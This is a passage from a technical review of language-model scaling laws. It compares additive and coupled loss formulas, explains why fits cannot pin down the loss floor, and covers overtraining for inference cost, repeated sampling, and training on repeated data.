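| Li and colleagues, mixed text | 0.41 | 1.48 | 0.47 | 1.98 | 0.88 |
| Meta | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Li and colleagues, code | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.77 | 1.16 | 1.28 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

On the mixed-text grid, the additive law's errors form a saddle. They are small in the middle and grow toward the corners, reaching several percent for small models trained on a great deal of text and large models trained on very little. Overtrained models lie toward the first of those corners. A harder test fitted both laws only to the low-compute edges of each grid, meaning small models with any amount of text and short runs with any model size. On the far larger runs held out from Meta's grid, the additive law was then off by 14.6 percent on average and the coupled law by 1.2 percent, though there were only three such runs.

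The additive law can, however, have larger errors near the compute-optimal ratio than for overtrained models. In another test on the mixed-text grid, *Skaling* held out the runs with the most compute at each of 14 ratios of tokens to parameters. The additive law's average error was 3.5 percent at 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, near the compute-optimal ratio, and 1.9 percent at 56 to 158. The coupled law's errors were 0.9 and 0.4 percent. The additive law likely did worse near the compute-optimal ratio because the saddle has another corner where both N and D are large, and predicting the balanced runs with the most compute means extrapolating toward it.

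The evidence for coupling is weakest on the runs that produced the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. There the coupled law predicts longer runs slightly better and larger models slightly worse, so the extra exponent improves the predictions little overall. On the code runs, k rises from 0.77 to 0.90 if the fit uses only the edges of the grid. *Skaling* suggests that training recipes account for part of the difference between datasets, because poor tuning can hide an interaction. Meta set the batch size and learning rate separately for each pair of N and D, which Hoffmann's team did not do in the same way. Nobody has tested this explanation by retraining one grid under both recipes.

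Huang and colleagues' baseline runs, which used a different optimizer, support strong coupling. On 64 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of passes, the typical error was 0.0070 nats for the additive law and 0.0019 for the coupled one. Their q of 3.75 corresponds to k = 0.27, slightly stronger coupling than on Meta's grid. Many of these runs repeat their text, so the estimate also depends on a formula for how much repeated tokens are worth.

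Li and colleagues represent the interaction differently. Their law, called Farseer, has nine fitted constants and the form

L(N, D) = f(N) + g(N)/D^h(N)

so both the size of the data term and the rate at which it shrinks depend on the model. In their fit the exponent h falls from about 0.46 at 100 million parameters to 0.31 at 1 billion and 0.19 at 10 billion. Small models therefore exhaust the benefit of extra text sooner. On six combinations outside the fitted grid, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, Farseer's average error was 0.50 percent and the additive law's was 2.68 percent. But when the *Skaling* team fitted Farseer to the same grid with their own procedure, its error on longer runs was 4.1 percent, twice the additive law's. They report that it is hard to fit and that Li's own procedure did not help much. The two groups agree that N and D interact but not on the formula.

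They also disagree about how the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute. Li and colleagues predict from their grid that it rises steadily. *Skaling*, using runs from that grid, finds that it falls, both in the coupled fit and in two estimates that assume no formula. At 2 × 10^25 operations, the additive fit gives a best ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter, while the coupled fit and the two other estimates give 20 to 40. On Meta's grid, the coupled fit gives a ratio that rises with compute. Whether the ratio rises or falls depends on whether α or β is larger, which differs between datasets. Coupling by itself does not determine the direction, because raising the whole sum to a power does not change where its minimum lies.

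### Which sweeps can separate size from data

A fit can split the excess loss between size and data only if the two vary independently in the runs. Many sweeps instead train every model at the same ratio, so that D = rN. The additive law then becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/r^β)/N^β

If α and β are equal, the loss is E + (A + B/r^α)/N^α, and the runs determine only the sum in brackets, not A and B separately. Suppose both exponents are 0.35 and every run uses r = 20 tokens per parameter. Then A = 400 and B = 1,000 give a sum of about 750, as do A = 700 and B = 143. The two fits agree for every run in the sweep, but size accounts for 53 percent of the excess loss in the first and 93 percent in the second. For a model with a billion parameters and 200 tokens per parameter, they predict excess losses of 0.39 and 0.51 nats.

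In practice the exponents α and β are close but not equal. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) proves that the instability of estimating A and B from a single tokens-per-parameter ratio grows with the inverse square of the gap between α and β, so halving the gap makes it four times as large. The instability comes from the choice of runs, so a different measure of fit does not remove it, and adding an interaction term creates one more poorly determined combination.

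Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 million to 77 million parameters on five collections of text. They fitted four scaling laws to two sets of runs, one at 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter and the other on a grid that crossed 10 model sizes with 12 amounts of text. The grid fits had lower errors on held-out runs in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons, and their average error was 0.156, compared with 0.237 for the fixed-ratio fits. For Wikipedia text, the fixed-ratio fit implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, where C is training compute, while the grid fit implied C^0.68. The comparisons reuse the same trained models with different random starts for the fitting program, so the 97.3 percent figure is weak evidence of how the result would vary with new training runs.

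The grid's advantage has not carried over to larger models so far. In five public releases of fully trained models, subsets chosen like the grid beat equal-sized subsets chosen by ratio in only 47 percent of comparisons. The subsets chosen by ratio did include several ratios, however, so they were not as narrow as a single-ratio sweep. The proof for a single ratio does not depend on model size, but the practical benefit of a full grid over several ratios remains unproven above 77 million parameters.

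Kricheli and colleagues also derive a test that a developer can apply before training, based on the spread of the planned ratios of tokens to parameters. Of 24 published designs, 11 pass. Hoffmann's sweep passes comfortably, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, so too narrow a range of ratios does not explain the problems with its published constants. A design with half its runs at 20 tokens per parameter and half at 400 also passes. If a design passes, a developer can use its runs to distinguish A from B reasonably well, but the runs may not determine the other constants.

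### Why the fits do not determine the floor

The constant E, the level at which the loss would flatten out, is the hardest to determine. *Skaling* reports that fitting a different form of the law to the same runs changes the estimate of E considerably.

| Runs | Floor, additive law | Floor, coupled law |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, mixed text | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Meta, all runs | 1.75 | 1.14 |
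| Meta, cheap edges only | 2.16 | 1.18 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.91 | 1.85 |

The top row is probably in bits per character, the unit Li and colleagues use, and the others are in nats per token. On Meta's grid, changing the form adds 0.61 nats to every model's estimated excess. Farseer has no real floor, because the loss predicted by Li's published fit falls almost to zero as N grows without limit. Text with an entropy near zero would be almost perfectly predictable, so these fits cannot be right far beyond the measured range. *Skaling* does not interpret its value of 0.03 as the true floor either.

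The cause is a tradeoff between the floor and the rate of decline. With k below 1 the excess shrinks more slowly, so a curve that looks as if it is flattening toward a high floor can equally be falling slowly toward a low one. For example, with n as the number of parameters in billions, compare

2.00 + 0.50/n^0.30 and 1.895 + 0.614/n^0.25

Between 100 million and 10 billion parameters, these two curves differ by at most about 0.01 nats. But their floors differ by 0.105 nats, and the estimated excess of a model with 10 billion parameters is 0.25 nats under one and 0.35 under the other. A careful sweep can measure losses to better than 0.01 nats, but that precision only helps if the experimenter knows the right formula. None of the runs in *Skaling* is large enough for the loss to have leveled off.

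Other results show the same weakness. Huang and colleagues required E to be at least 0.5, and the fitted value was at that limit for every form of the law they tried. When they removed the limit, E fell to between 0 and 0.3 with no change in the quality of the fit. When Schaeffer and colleagues shifted the parameter counts of Hoffmann's models, E moved from 1.57 to 1.90 nats. They call this rise gentle, and the largest shifts were extreme, but the 0.33-nat range is about twice Chinchilla's combined size and data terms in the replication by Besiroglu and colleagues.

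The error bars on a fitted floor do not include uncertainty about which formula to use. *Skaling* estimates the floor on Meta's grid as 1.75 ± 0.02 with the additive law and 1.14 ± 0.06 with the coupled law. Each range shows how much the estimate varies when the same formula is fitted to different subsets of the runs.

### From the floor to the distance from the truth

Even the correct formula and unlimited precision would not give the entropy of text, because the floor also includes any error that remains at every size. Such an error could come from a pattern that no transformer of the given design can represent, or from a flaw in training that more compute does not fix. For example, the losses level off at 1.8 nats if the entropy is 1.8 and no error remains, or if the entropy is 1.5 and 0.3 nats of error remain. Every run can have exactly the same loss in both cases, so no sweep of this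 architecture can distinguish them.

The excess above a fitted floor can therefore be smaller than a model's divergence from the truth, if the floor contains lasting error, or larger, if the fit has put the floor below the entropy. An independent estimate of the entropy could resolve this, but it would have to apply to the same text with the same context available, and be accurate to a few hundredths of a nat, because these errors are often no larger than that.

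Comparing two models gives a lower bound on the worse model's divergence from the true distribution, without any fit. Divergence cannot be negative, so the entropy is at most the loss of the best model measured on the same text. In Huang and colleagues' baseline, the model with 60 million parameters reached a loss of 2.60 nats after four passes over 10.9 billion tokens, and the best transformer with 778 million parameters reached 2.04. The smaller model's divergence is therefore at least 0.55 nats per token. Without further assumptions, the only upper bound is its whole loss, 2.60 nats, because entropy cannot be negative. Both bounds apply to the weights that training produced. The best weights for a model of that size could have a lower divergence, and the model's loss was still falling slightly between the third and fourth passes.

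## Experiments with small models trained past the compute-optimal ratio

A training sweep finds the least compute needed to train a model to a given loss, but it leaves out the compute for running the model afterwards (inference), which can be substantial. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, cite Google's estimate that inference accounted for 60 percent of the company's machine learning energy use between 2019 and 2021.

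Training takes about 6N operations per token, but a model in use needs only about 2N for each token it reads or writes, because the weights no longer change. If the model processes S tokens over its lifetime, the total compute is

6ND + 2NS

The parameter count N affects both training and inference compute, while the number of training tokens D affects only training compute. A smaller model therefore saves compute on every token it serves, and the extra training text that makes up for the missing parameters adds compute only once, during training.

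Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, minimized this total for a fixed loss, using the additive law of Hoffmann's team. One percent more text adds one percent to the training compute. One percent more parameters adds one percent to both training and serving, so it costs 1 + S/(3D) times as much. At the optimum the gains must be in the same proportion as the costs:

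αA/N^α = (1 + S/(3D)) · βB/D^β

If the model will serve no tokens, this is the balance condition from the sweeps. If it will serve three times as many tokens as it trained on, the marginal return to parameters should be twice the marginal return to text. The equation has no general closed-form solution, so Sardana's team solved it numerically.

### Replacing a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose a developer wants a model half the size of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, to reach the same loss. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, Chinchilla's size term is 0.0815 nats and its data term is 0.0752, which together put its loss 0.1567 nats above the irreducible loss. Halving the parameters multiplies the size term by 2^0.3478, which raises it to 0.1037 and leaves 0.0530 for the data term. Reducing the data term to that value,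 by a factor of 1.42, takes 1.42^(1/0.3658), or 2.6, times as much text, about 3.65 trillion tokens.

Training the smaller model takes 7.66 × 10^23 operations instead of 5.88 × 10^23, or 30 percent more. It then uses 7 × 10^10 fewer operations per served token, so the savings equal the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion served tokens. The table repeats the calculation for smaller models with the same loss.

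| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (70 billion = 1) | Served tokens to break even | Size term's share of excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | – | 52% |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 104 | 1.3 | 2.5 trillion | 66% |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 810 | 3.3 | 14 trillion | 80% |
| 15 billion | 76 trillion | 5,100 | 12 | 57 trillion | 89% |
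| 12 billion | 1,300 trillion | 108,000 | 160 | 800 trillion | 96% |

At 10.7 billion parameters, the size term alone reaches 0.1567 nats, as much as Chinchilla's size and data terms combined. Under the additive law, a model smaller than this cannot match Chinchilla's loss with any amount of text, and the training compute needed to match it becomes prohibitive well before models get that small.

These figures depend on the constants and on the form of the law. With the original unrounded constants, the 35-billion-parameter model would need only 1.8 times as much text and 8 percent less training compute than Chinchilla, because those constants imply that Chinchilla was trained on too little text. The coupled law in *Skaling* also has a smallest usable size, because even with unlimited text its loss cannot fall below E + (A/N^α)^k. If the two terms inside its brackets are equal for a given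 model, the smallest model that could match it has 2^(1/α) times fewer parameters. That is about 7 times fewer if α is 0.35 but only 4 times fewer if α is 0.5, and a value of α from one law does not apply to the other.

### How much smaller to go

Beyond the break-even point, the 35-billion-parameter model uses less total compute than the 70-billion-parameter one, but another size may use even less. By the balance condition, 35 billion parameters is the best size at this loss if the model will serve about 9.4 trillion tokens. Total compute is then 25 percent lower than with 70 billion parameters.

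Sardana's team also estimated costs in dollars. Hardware is much less efficient at generating text than at training, because it must generate one token at a time. They assumed training uses 50 percent of a chip's peak speed and generation uses 1 percent, the low end of the range they cite. The table gives their results for a model that serves about 5 trillion tokens at a loss of 1.96 nats. The last column follows from their constants.

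| Plan | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Saving | Size term's share of excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least training compute | 30 billion | 1.56 trillion | 52 | – | 46% |
| Least total compute | 16.4 billion | 3.27 trillion | 199 | 16% of compute | 56% |
| Least total cost | 8.58 billion | 12.1 trillion | 1,410 | 58% of cost | 70% |

The first row has 52 tokens per parameter instead of 20 because Sardana and colleagues used Hoffmann's published constants, slightly adjusted for rounding. This makes the exact sizes doubtful, but the direction of the shift still holds, because compute that grows with N and not with D always favors a smaller model trained on more text.

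Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025) object in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* that the method is impractical because a developer has to know before training how many tokens the model will serve over its lifetime. A rough forecast may be good enough, though. If a developer builds the 35-billion-parameter model for 9.4 trillion served tokens and it serves only 2.5 trillion, total compute is about 8 percent higher than with the best model size.

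Their other point, that the number of parameters is an imperfect guide to serving cost, is harder to rebut. In their measurements, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced tokens faster than Qwen3-0.6B, which has the same number of layers and less than half the parameters. They also redesigned a 3-billion-parameter model to run up to 42 percent faster than Llama 3.2 3B, with better accuracy after identical training. A developer could therefore get some of the savings of a smaller model without reducing N.

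2N also leaves out the compute for attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with earlier ones. According to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, attention adds roughly twice the product of the number of layers, the attention width and the context length for each token. For the 6-billion-parameter design in Sardana's experiments, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this equals 2N at a context of about 46,000 tokens. 2N is therefore more accurate for short conversations than for long documents.

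### Runs at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter

Hoffmann's sweep had few runs at ratios this high. To find out whether small models keep improving, Sardana's team trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters in a single pass over web text and code. Only the smallest model went up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The maximum was 1,000 for the 370-million-parameter model and 500 for the 2.5-billion-parameter model, and the 6-billion-parameter model had a single run at 20.

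Loss kept falling at every model size, though each reduction took many more tokens. The average score on a broad set of benchmark tasks also kept rising. Between 20 and 500 tokens per parameter, the lines of loss against compute were almost parallel. An earlier analysis had proposed a critical size, about 30 percent of the compute-optimal one, below which a model could not match the larger model's loss however much text it was trained on. Sardana's team saw no plateau, and so found no evidence of a critical size.

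The lack of a plateau, however, is weak evidence against a smallest usable size. Under the additive law, a small model's loss keeps falling as training text is added but never drops below E + A/N^α. With the replication's constants, 90 percent of the excess loss of a model with 150 million parameters and 10,000 tokens per parameter comes from its limited size. Yet the last doubling of its training text would still have lowered the loss by 0.02 nats, a measurable amount.

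The runs give better evidence of how fast the gains shrink. Sardana's team fitted the additive law first to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, then to sets that also included runs with higher ratios.

| Runs in the fit | α | β | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.08 | 0.13 | 7.199 | 25.97 | 0.17 |
| Up to 500 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 17.07 | 35.80 | 0.95 |
| All | 0.18 | 0.24 | 33.66 | 138.9 | 1.45 |

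Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens per parameter lowers the smallest model's predicted loss by a little over half a nat with the constants in the top row, but by about a third of a nat with those in the bottom row. A developer who extrapolates from ordinary ratios would therefore overestimate the benefit of extra text. None of the fits described the smallest model's long runs well, and Sardana's team concluded that the formula was not flexible enough to describe both small and larger models. This would be expected if size and data interact.

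The large shifts in the constants also show that 47 runs determine them poorly. Kricheli and colleagues note that a design with such varied ratios should separate the effects of size and data well, but that does not help if the formula is wrong. Applied to the earlier example, the constants fitted to all runs imply that a 35-billion-parameter model would need about four times Chinchilla's text and twice its training compute. These constants come from different text and from models of at most 6 billion parameters, so they only roughly indicate that the 30 percent figure may be optimistic.

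### Predicting an overtrained model

Extrapolation worked much better for Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. Assuming that α and β are equal, they rewrote the additive law in terms of training compute C and the number of tokens per parameter M:

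L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η))/C^η

Here η is half the common exponent, and a (in the size term) and b (in the data term) are the old A and B multiplied by 6^η. As compute grows, the excess loss falls at the same rate for every fixed ratio, so overtraining moves the curve up without changing its slope on a logarithmic plot. The measured curves followed this pattern for ratios from 20 to 640.

They fitted the four constants to only five runs. Four used 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth, an 11-million-parameter model, used 320. They then used the fit to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, a run that took 300 times as much compute. This prediction and one for a 6.9-billion-parameter model near the compute-optimal ratio were each off by 0.7 percent.

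This accuracy is impressive for planning, but it is weaker evidence about the separate errors. An error of 0.7 percent in a loss of 2.5 nats is almost 0.02 nats, about a quarter of Chinchilla's data term. Five runs are also too few to test a formula with four constants very well. Runs at 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the trend, and predictions were often poor for models trained on filtered English web text and tested on code.

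Gadre's team then related loss to performance on 17 benchmark tasks. The average error rate followed

error = u − v·e^(−wL)

with u, v and w as fitted constants, so equal reductions in loss bring larger gains as the loss gets lower. By chaining this formula to the loss law, they predicted the average error of the 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.05 percent of its value for one training collection and 2.94 percent for another. For the overtrained 1.4-billion-parameter model the prediction was off by 3.6 percent. Single tasks were far less predictable. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, the prediction for the larger model missed by 26 to 82 percent. The average was fragile too: without one 1.4-billion-parameter run in the fit, the smallest of these errors grew from 0.05 to 10.64 percent.

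Because this formula depends only on loss, it predicts the same average score for an overtrained model and a compute-optimal one with equal loss. The data supported this reasonably well for models trained on the same text, so the source of the excess loss seems to matter little for average scores, though it may still matter for particular tasks. Gadre and colleagues also left open whether the benefits of overtraining last through post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a product.

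### Choosing size, text and number of attempts together

Sardana's method assumes that a model answers each request once. Many systems instead generate several answers and keep one that passes a check. A smaller model can then make more attempts for the same compute. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) choose N, D and the number of attempts, s, together. They set one limit on training compute, 6ND, and another on the compute per generated token across all attempts, 2Ns, so halving N doubles the number of attempts allowed.

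The experiments measure success by the chance that at least one of s attempts is correct, usually called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^s. Using the average p for a whole test in this formula would overstate the success rate. Suppose a model always answers one question correctly and always fails another. Its average p is 0.5, so the formula gives 99.9 percent after ten attempts, but the true rate stays at 50 percent.

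One of their two forecasting methods adds a term G/s^γ to the additive loss law and fits the result to the average of −ln(pass@k) over the questions. The other uses a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) to model how p varies across questions. The distribution's shape depends on the predicted loss. Under both methods, the best model is much smaller and trained on much more text than the ratio of 20 would give.

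To test the forecasts, Roberts' team took 85 models from the sweep by Porian and colleagues and trained 21 more at higher ratios with the same recipe. All had fewer than a billion parameters. When fitted only to the 85 older models, the loss method had an average error of 2.8 percent on the new ones and the accuracy method had an average error of 8.4 percent. Both predicted somewhat better performance than the new models achieved. The team also compared the best overtrained model with the best conventional one on eight tasks, four from existing benchmarks and four made up of questions written by larger language models. Training compute was 2.56 × 10^19 operations and the limit on 2Ns was 2 × 10^9. The overtrained model did better on all eight tasks. The table gives pass@k for four of them, with model sizes in brackets. For two of the four, it also gives pass@k after fine-tuning on the answers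 to that task's training questions.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| SciQ (science questions) | 1.20% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| SciQ, fine-tuned | 66.8% (84 million) | 57.6% (347 million) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |
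| ARC-Easy, fine-tuned | 8.2% (37 million) | 3.4% (455 million) |

LAMBADA gives the fairest comparison. At this budget, the 455-million-parameter model had about 20 training tokens per parameter and could make two attempts, while the 37-million-parameter model had about 3,100 and could make 27. On five of the eight tasks, the conventional model had 901 million parameters, only about 5 training tokens per parameter, and a single attempt. Some of the wider gaps may therefore be due to a weak baseline. Several scores are also close to zero, and pass@k counts a success even if nobody could tell which of the 27 answers was right.

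The advantage remained after fine-tuning on all three tasks that Roberts' team tried, though on SciQ it shrank from more than five times the score to 1.2 times. The best ratio also moved back somewhat toward the conventional one, which fits other evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. These results only partly answer Gadre's question, because fine-tuning on one task's own questions is much simpler than the post-training of commercial models. Roberts' team also extended its forecasts to 10^25 operations, almost 400,000 times its largest training budget, and these forecasts remain untested.

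The winning model, which has 37 million parameters, probably approximates the distribution of text less well than the 455-million-parameter model. With the replication's constants, which come from other training text, the smaller model's excess loss would be about 1.31 nats, 86 percent of it from the size term. The larger model's would be 0.94 nats, split evenly between the size and data terms. On tasks where one correct answer is enough, repeated attempts make up for the smaller model's higher loss.

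### The balance of errors after overtraining

In Gadre's form of the law, the split between the size and data terms depends only on the number of tokens per parameter. The table assumes a compute-optimal ratio of 20 and an exponent of 0.35 for both terms. The highest ratio is for Llama 3 8B and comes from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

| Tokens per parameter | Size term's share of excess | Increase in excess at equal training compute | Training compute for equal loss |
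|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | – | 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 4% | 1.25 |
| 640 | 77% | 19% | 2.7 |
| 1,875 | 83% | 33% | 5.2 |

Deliberate overtraining therefore makes a model parameter-limited, and the imbalance is greater under the coupled law. With k = 0.41, the value fitted to Li's mixed-text runs, approximation error would make up about 90 percent of the excess if the two terms inside the law's brackets were in the same proportion as in the table row for 640 tokens per parameter.

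The 35-billion-parameter model in the example has the same loss as Chinchilla. If the size term is approximation error, the best model with 35 billion parameters is 0.104 nats above the floor, compared with 0.081 for the best model of Chinchilla's size. Training brings the smaller model within 0.053 nats of the best model of its size, while Chinchilla remains 0.075 nats from the best of its own.

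The shares could overstate approximation error, because none of the three groups tuned the optimizer separately for each high ratio. Gadre's team kept the settings they had chosen at 20 tokens per parameter, Roberts' team used one fixed recipe, and Sardana's team used one learning rate for each model size. If these settings work poorly for very long runs, small models will seem to run out of capacity sooner than they do, and the fitted size term may include some of the resulting optimization error.

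## Experiments with a fixed amount of text

In single-pass training, a larger sample also means more update steps, but repeating text lets a developer separate the two effects. Suppose a developer trains on U unique tokens for R epochs, or passes over the text, so that the number of training tokens is D = RU. Raising R while U stays fixed adds update steps but no new text, so any fall in loss comes from better optimization. If U rises and R falls so that D stays fixed, the number of steps doesn't change, and any fall in loss comes from the larger sample.

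Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, made both comparisons for models with 23 million to 361 million parameters. They estimated how many fresh tokens would lower the loss as much as one repeated token. In the second epoch, a repeated token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh ones. So if a developer doubles the length of a single-pass run, most of the improvement comes from the extra training steps, and repeating the same text would have lowered the loss almost as much. This supports interpreting the data term of a single-pass scaling law as error from undertraining, at least for the next doubling. Repeated tokens are worth less in later epochs because the model starts to memorize the sample.

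### The four-epoch rule

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) ran the first large study of this kind in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on subsets of C4, for up to 900 billion tokens and up to 1,500 epochs. They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, and an identical model for one epoch on 178 billion. The loss of the four-epoch model was only 0.5 percent higher. This study is the source of the common rule that training for up to four epochs is almost as good as training on fresh text.

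To extend the additive loss law, Muennighoff's team replaced D with an effective number of tokens:

D_eff = U·[1 + R*·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

The constant R* sets how fast repeated text loses its value, and the fit put it at about 15. At that value, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and 16 epochs are worth 10.5. No amount of repetition is worth more than 16 epochs of fresh text. The law applies the same kind of discount to parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for U tokens.

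Another experiment indicates how much a single pass over the text leaves unlearned. For 100 million tokens, the compute-optimal single-pass model has about 7 million parameters. Using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs cut the loss by more than half, without any new text. Because the experiment increased model size and training length together, it does not show how much of the gain came from reducing approximation error and how much from reducing optimization error.

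Under the formula, effective data never falls as R rises, so the predicted loss never rises. But Muennighoff and colleagues saw the actual loss rise in some runs, including runs of 44 epochs. They expected suitable regularization, meaning any change to training that discourages memorization, to prevent this.

### Fixed text and unlimited compute

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They fixed the training set at 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the lowest loss that any amount of compute could reach. Weight decay, a common form of regularization, pulls the weights slightly toward zero at every step. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many epochs or too many parameters raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss with this recipe was 3.75 nats.

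Kim's team then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for each model size. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss now fell steadily up to 1.4 billion parameters, where the ratio of parameters to tokens is 140 times Chinchilla's. With n as the number of parameters in billions, the losses followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/n^1.02

At 1.4 billion parameters the size term is only 0.035 nats, so an infinitely large model trained this way would be barely better. The curve has three constants fitted to only four points, though the estimated limit varied by at most 0.02 nats across three random seeds.

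The limit of 3.43 nats can nonetheless be lowered without more text. Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of several models trained on the same tokens with different random starting weights and data orders. An ensemble of just three models, each with 300 million parameters, had a loss below 3.43. The estimated limit was 3.34 for infinitely many models of that size, and 3.27 when each was trained for longer with less weight decay. For infinitely many models of unlimited size, it was 3.17. At least some of the loss that seemed to come from a shortage of text was therefore due to how the single model was trained.

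Most of the benefit of an ensemble does not depend on its extra parameters. Kim's team sampled text from an ensemble of eight models and trained a single 300-million-parameter student on a mixture of the sampled and original text. The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of the student's size trained directly. The student kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage over the directly trained model with one-eighth of the ensemble's parameters. The result also shows that networks of this size can do better than direct training had suggested.

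Kim estimates that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17 nats. This estimate comes from extrapolating both the number of models in the ensemble and their size. To match the best ensemble the team trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text. The advantage was similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens of text.

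These experiments give a rough split of the error at 200 million tokens. Kim's fits of loss against the amount of text level off at 1.89 to 1.96 nats for all three recipes. If the floor is 1.9, the standard recipe's best model is 1.85 nats above it. Better training on the same text removes 0.58 nats of that, or 31 percent, and removing the other 1.27 requires more text. The floors are estimated from only four amounts of text, so the split could be quite inaccurate, but a shortage of text is clearly the larger problem at this scale.

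### Three regimes and the three errors

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how the value of repeats depends on the model. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay. Their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U + ηD′)^β

where D′ is the number of extra tokens made from the original text by repetition or paraphrasing. The token effectiveness η is the fraction of a fresh token that each is worth on average. With r = D′/U, the number of extra epochs,

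η = (R*/r)·(1 − e^(−r/R*)) and R* = K·(U/N)^ρ·N^σ

This is Muennighoff's formula, except that R* depends on the model. For repetition, the fit gave ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41, so R* shrinks as the model grows and as it gets more unique text per parameter. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, R* is about 19 for a model with 14 million parameters and about 4 for one with 600 million. Holding R* constant raised the error on left-out runs by 40 percent.

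Qin and colleagues use the law to define three regimes for a model of a given size:

- A run is compute-bound if more passes over its text would still lower the loss.
- It is data-bound if more passes would no longer help but fresh text would.
- It is model-bound if its loss has reached E + A/N^α, so that only more parameters would help.

The gap that extra passes can close corresponds to optimization error, the gap that only fresh text can close corresponds to estimation error, and the size term corresponds to approximation error. The table gives these gaps in nats, calculated from Qin's constants, for models trained for one pass over 20 tokens per parameter.

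| Parameters | Closed by unlimited repeats | Closed only by fresh text | Closed only by more parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 1.74 | 0.78 | 1.57 |
| 600 million | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

For the 600-million-parameter model, undertraining therefore accounts for half of the data term. These figures are rough because the fit is typically off by about 4 percent of the loss, or 0.1 nats for a model of this size, which is more than the smallest entry in the table. They also depend on the assumption that size and data contribute separately. The gap in the first column includes only what repetition can fix, and Kim's ensembles closed more of the gap on the same text by other means.

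The regimes also differ from the limiting states, which are defined by which improvement would lower the loss most. If the 600-million-parameter model gained nothing more from repeating its text, it would be data-bound in Qin's sense. But doubling its parameters would lower the loss by about 0.12 nats, while doubling its unique text would lower it by only about 0.06, so the model would be parameter-limited even though it had run out of fresh text.

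Qin and colleagues conclude from the fitted law that four epochs suit only models of around 3 billion parameters near the Chinchilla ratio, and that fewer epochs are better for larger models or larger text budgets. They extrapolated all their advice for models of 3 billion parameters and above from models at least five times smaller. When they tested extrapolation by fitting the law to only the two smallest model sizes, the typical error on the larger ones was about 8 percent, or 0.2 nats at a loss of 2.7.

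### When repeats raise the loss

Because η cannot be negative, Qin's law has the same defect as Muennighoff's. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count repeated tokens as fresh and add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P·(R−1)·N/U

where D includes repeats. Extra passes lower the data term in full, as better optimization should, while the penalty covers the damage from learning the quirks of a finite sample. The damage grows with the number of parameters per unique token. With hundreds of models of up to 1 billion parameters and 16 epochs, this law fitted much better than effective data did, and it also fitted Muennighoff's own runs better.

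The choice of scaling law changes which model a developer should train. Lovelace's team trained the model that each law implied was best for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. They used the more flexible four-constant version of their penalty.

| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, repeats counted as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
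| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

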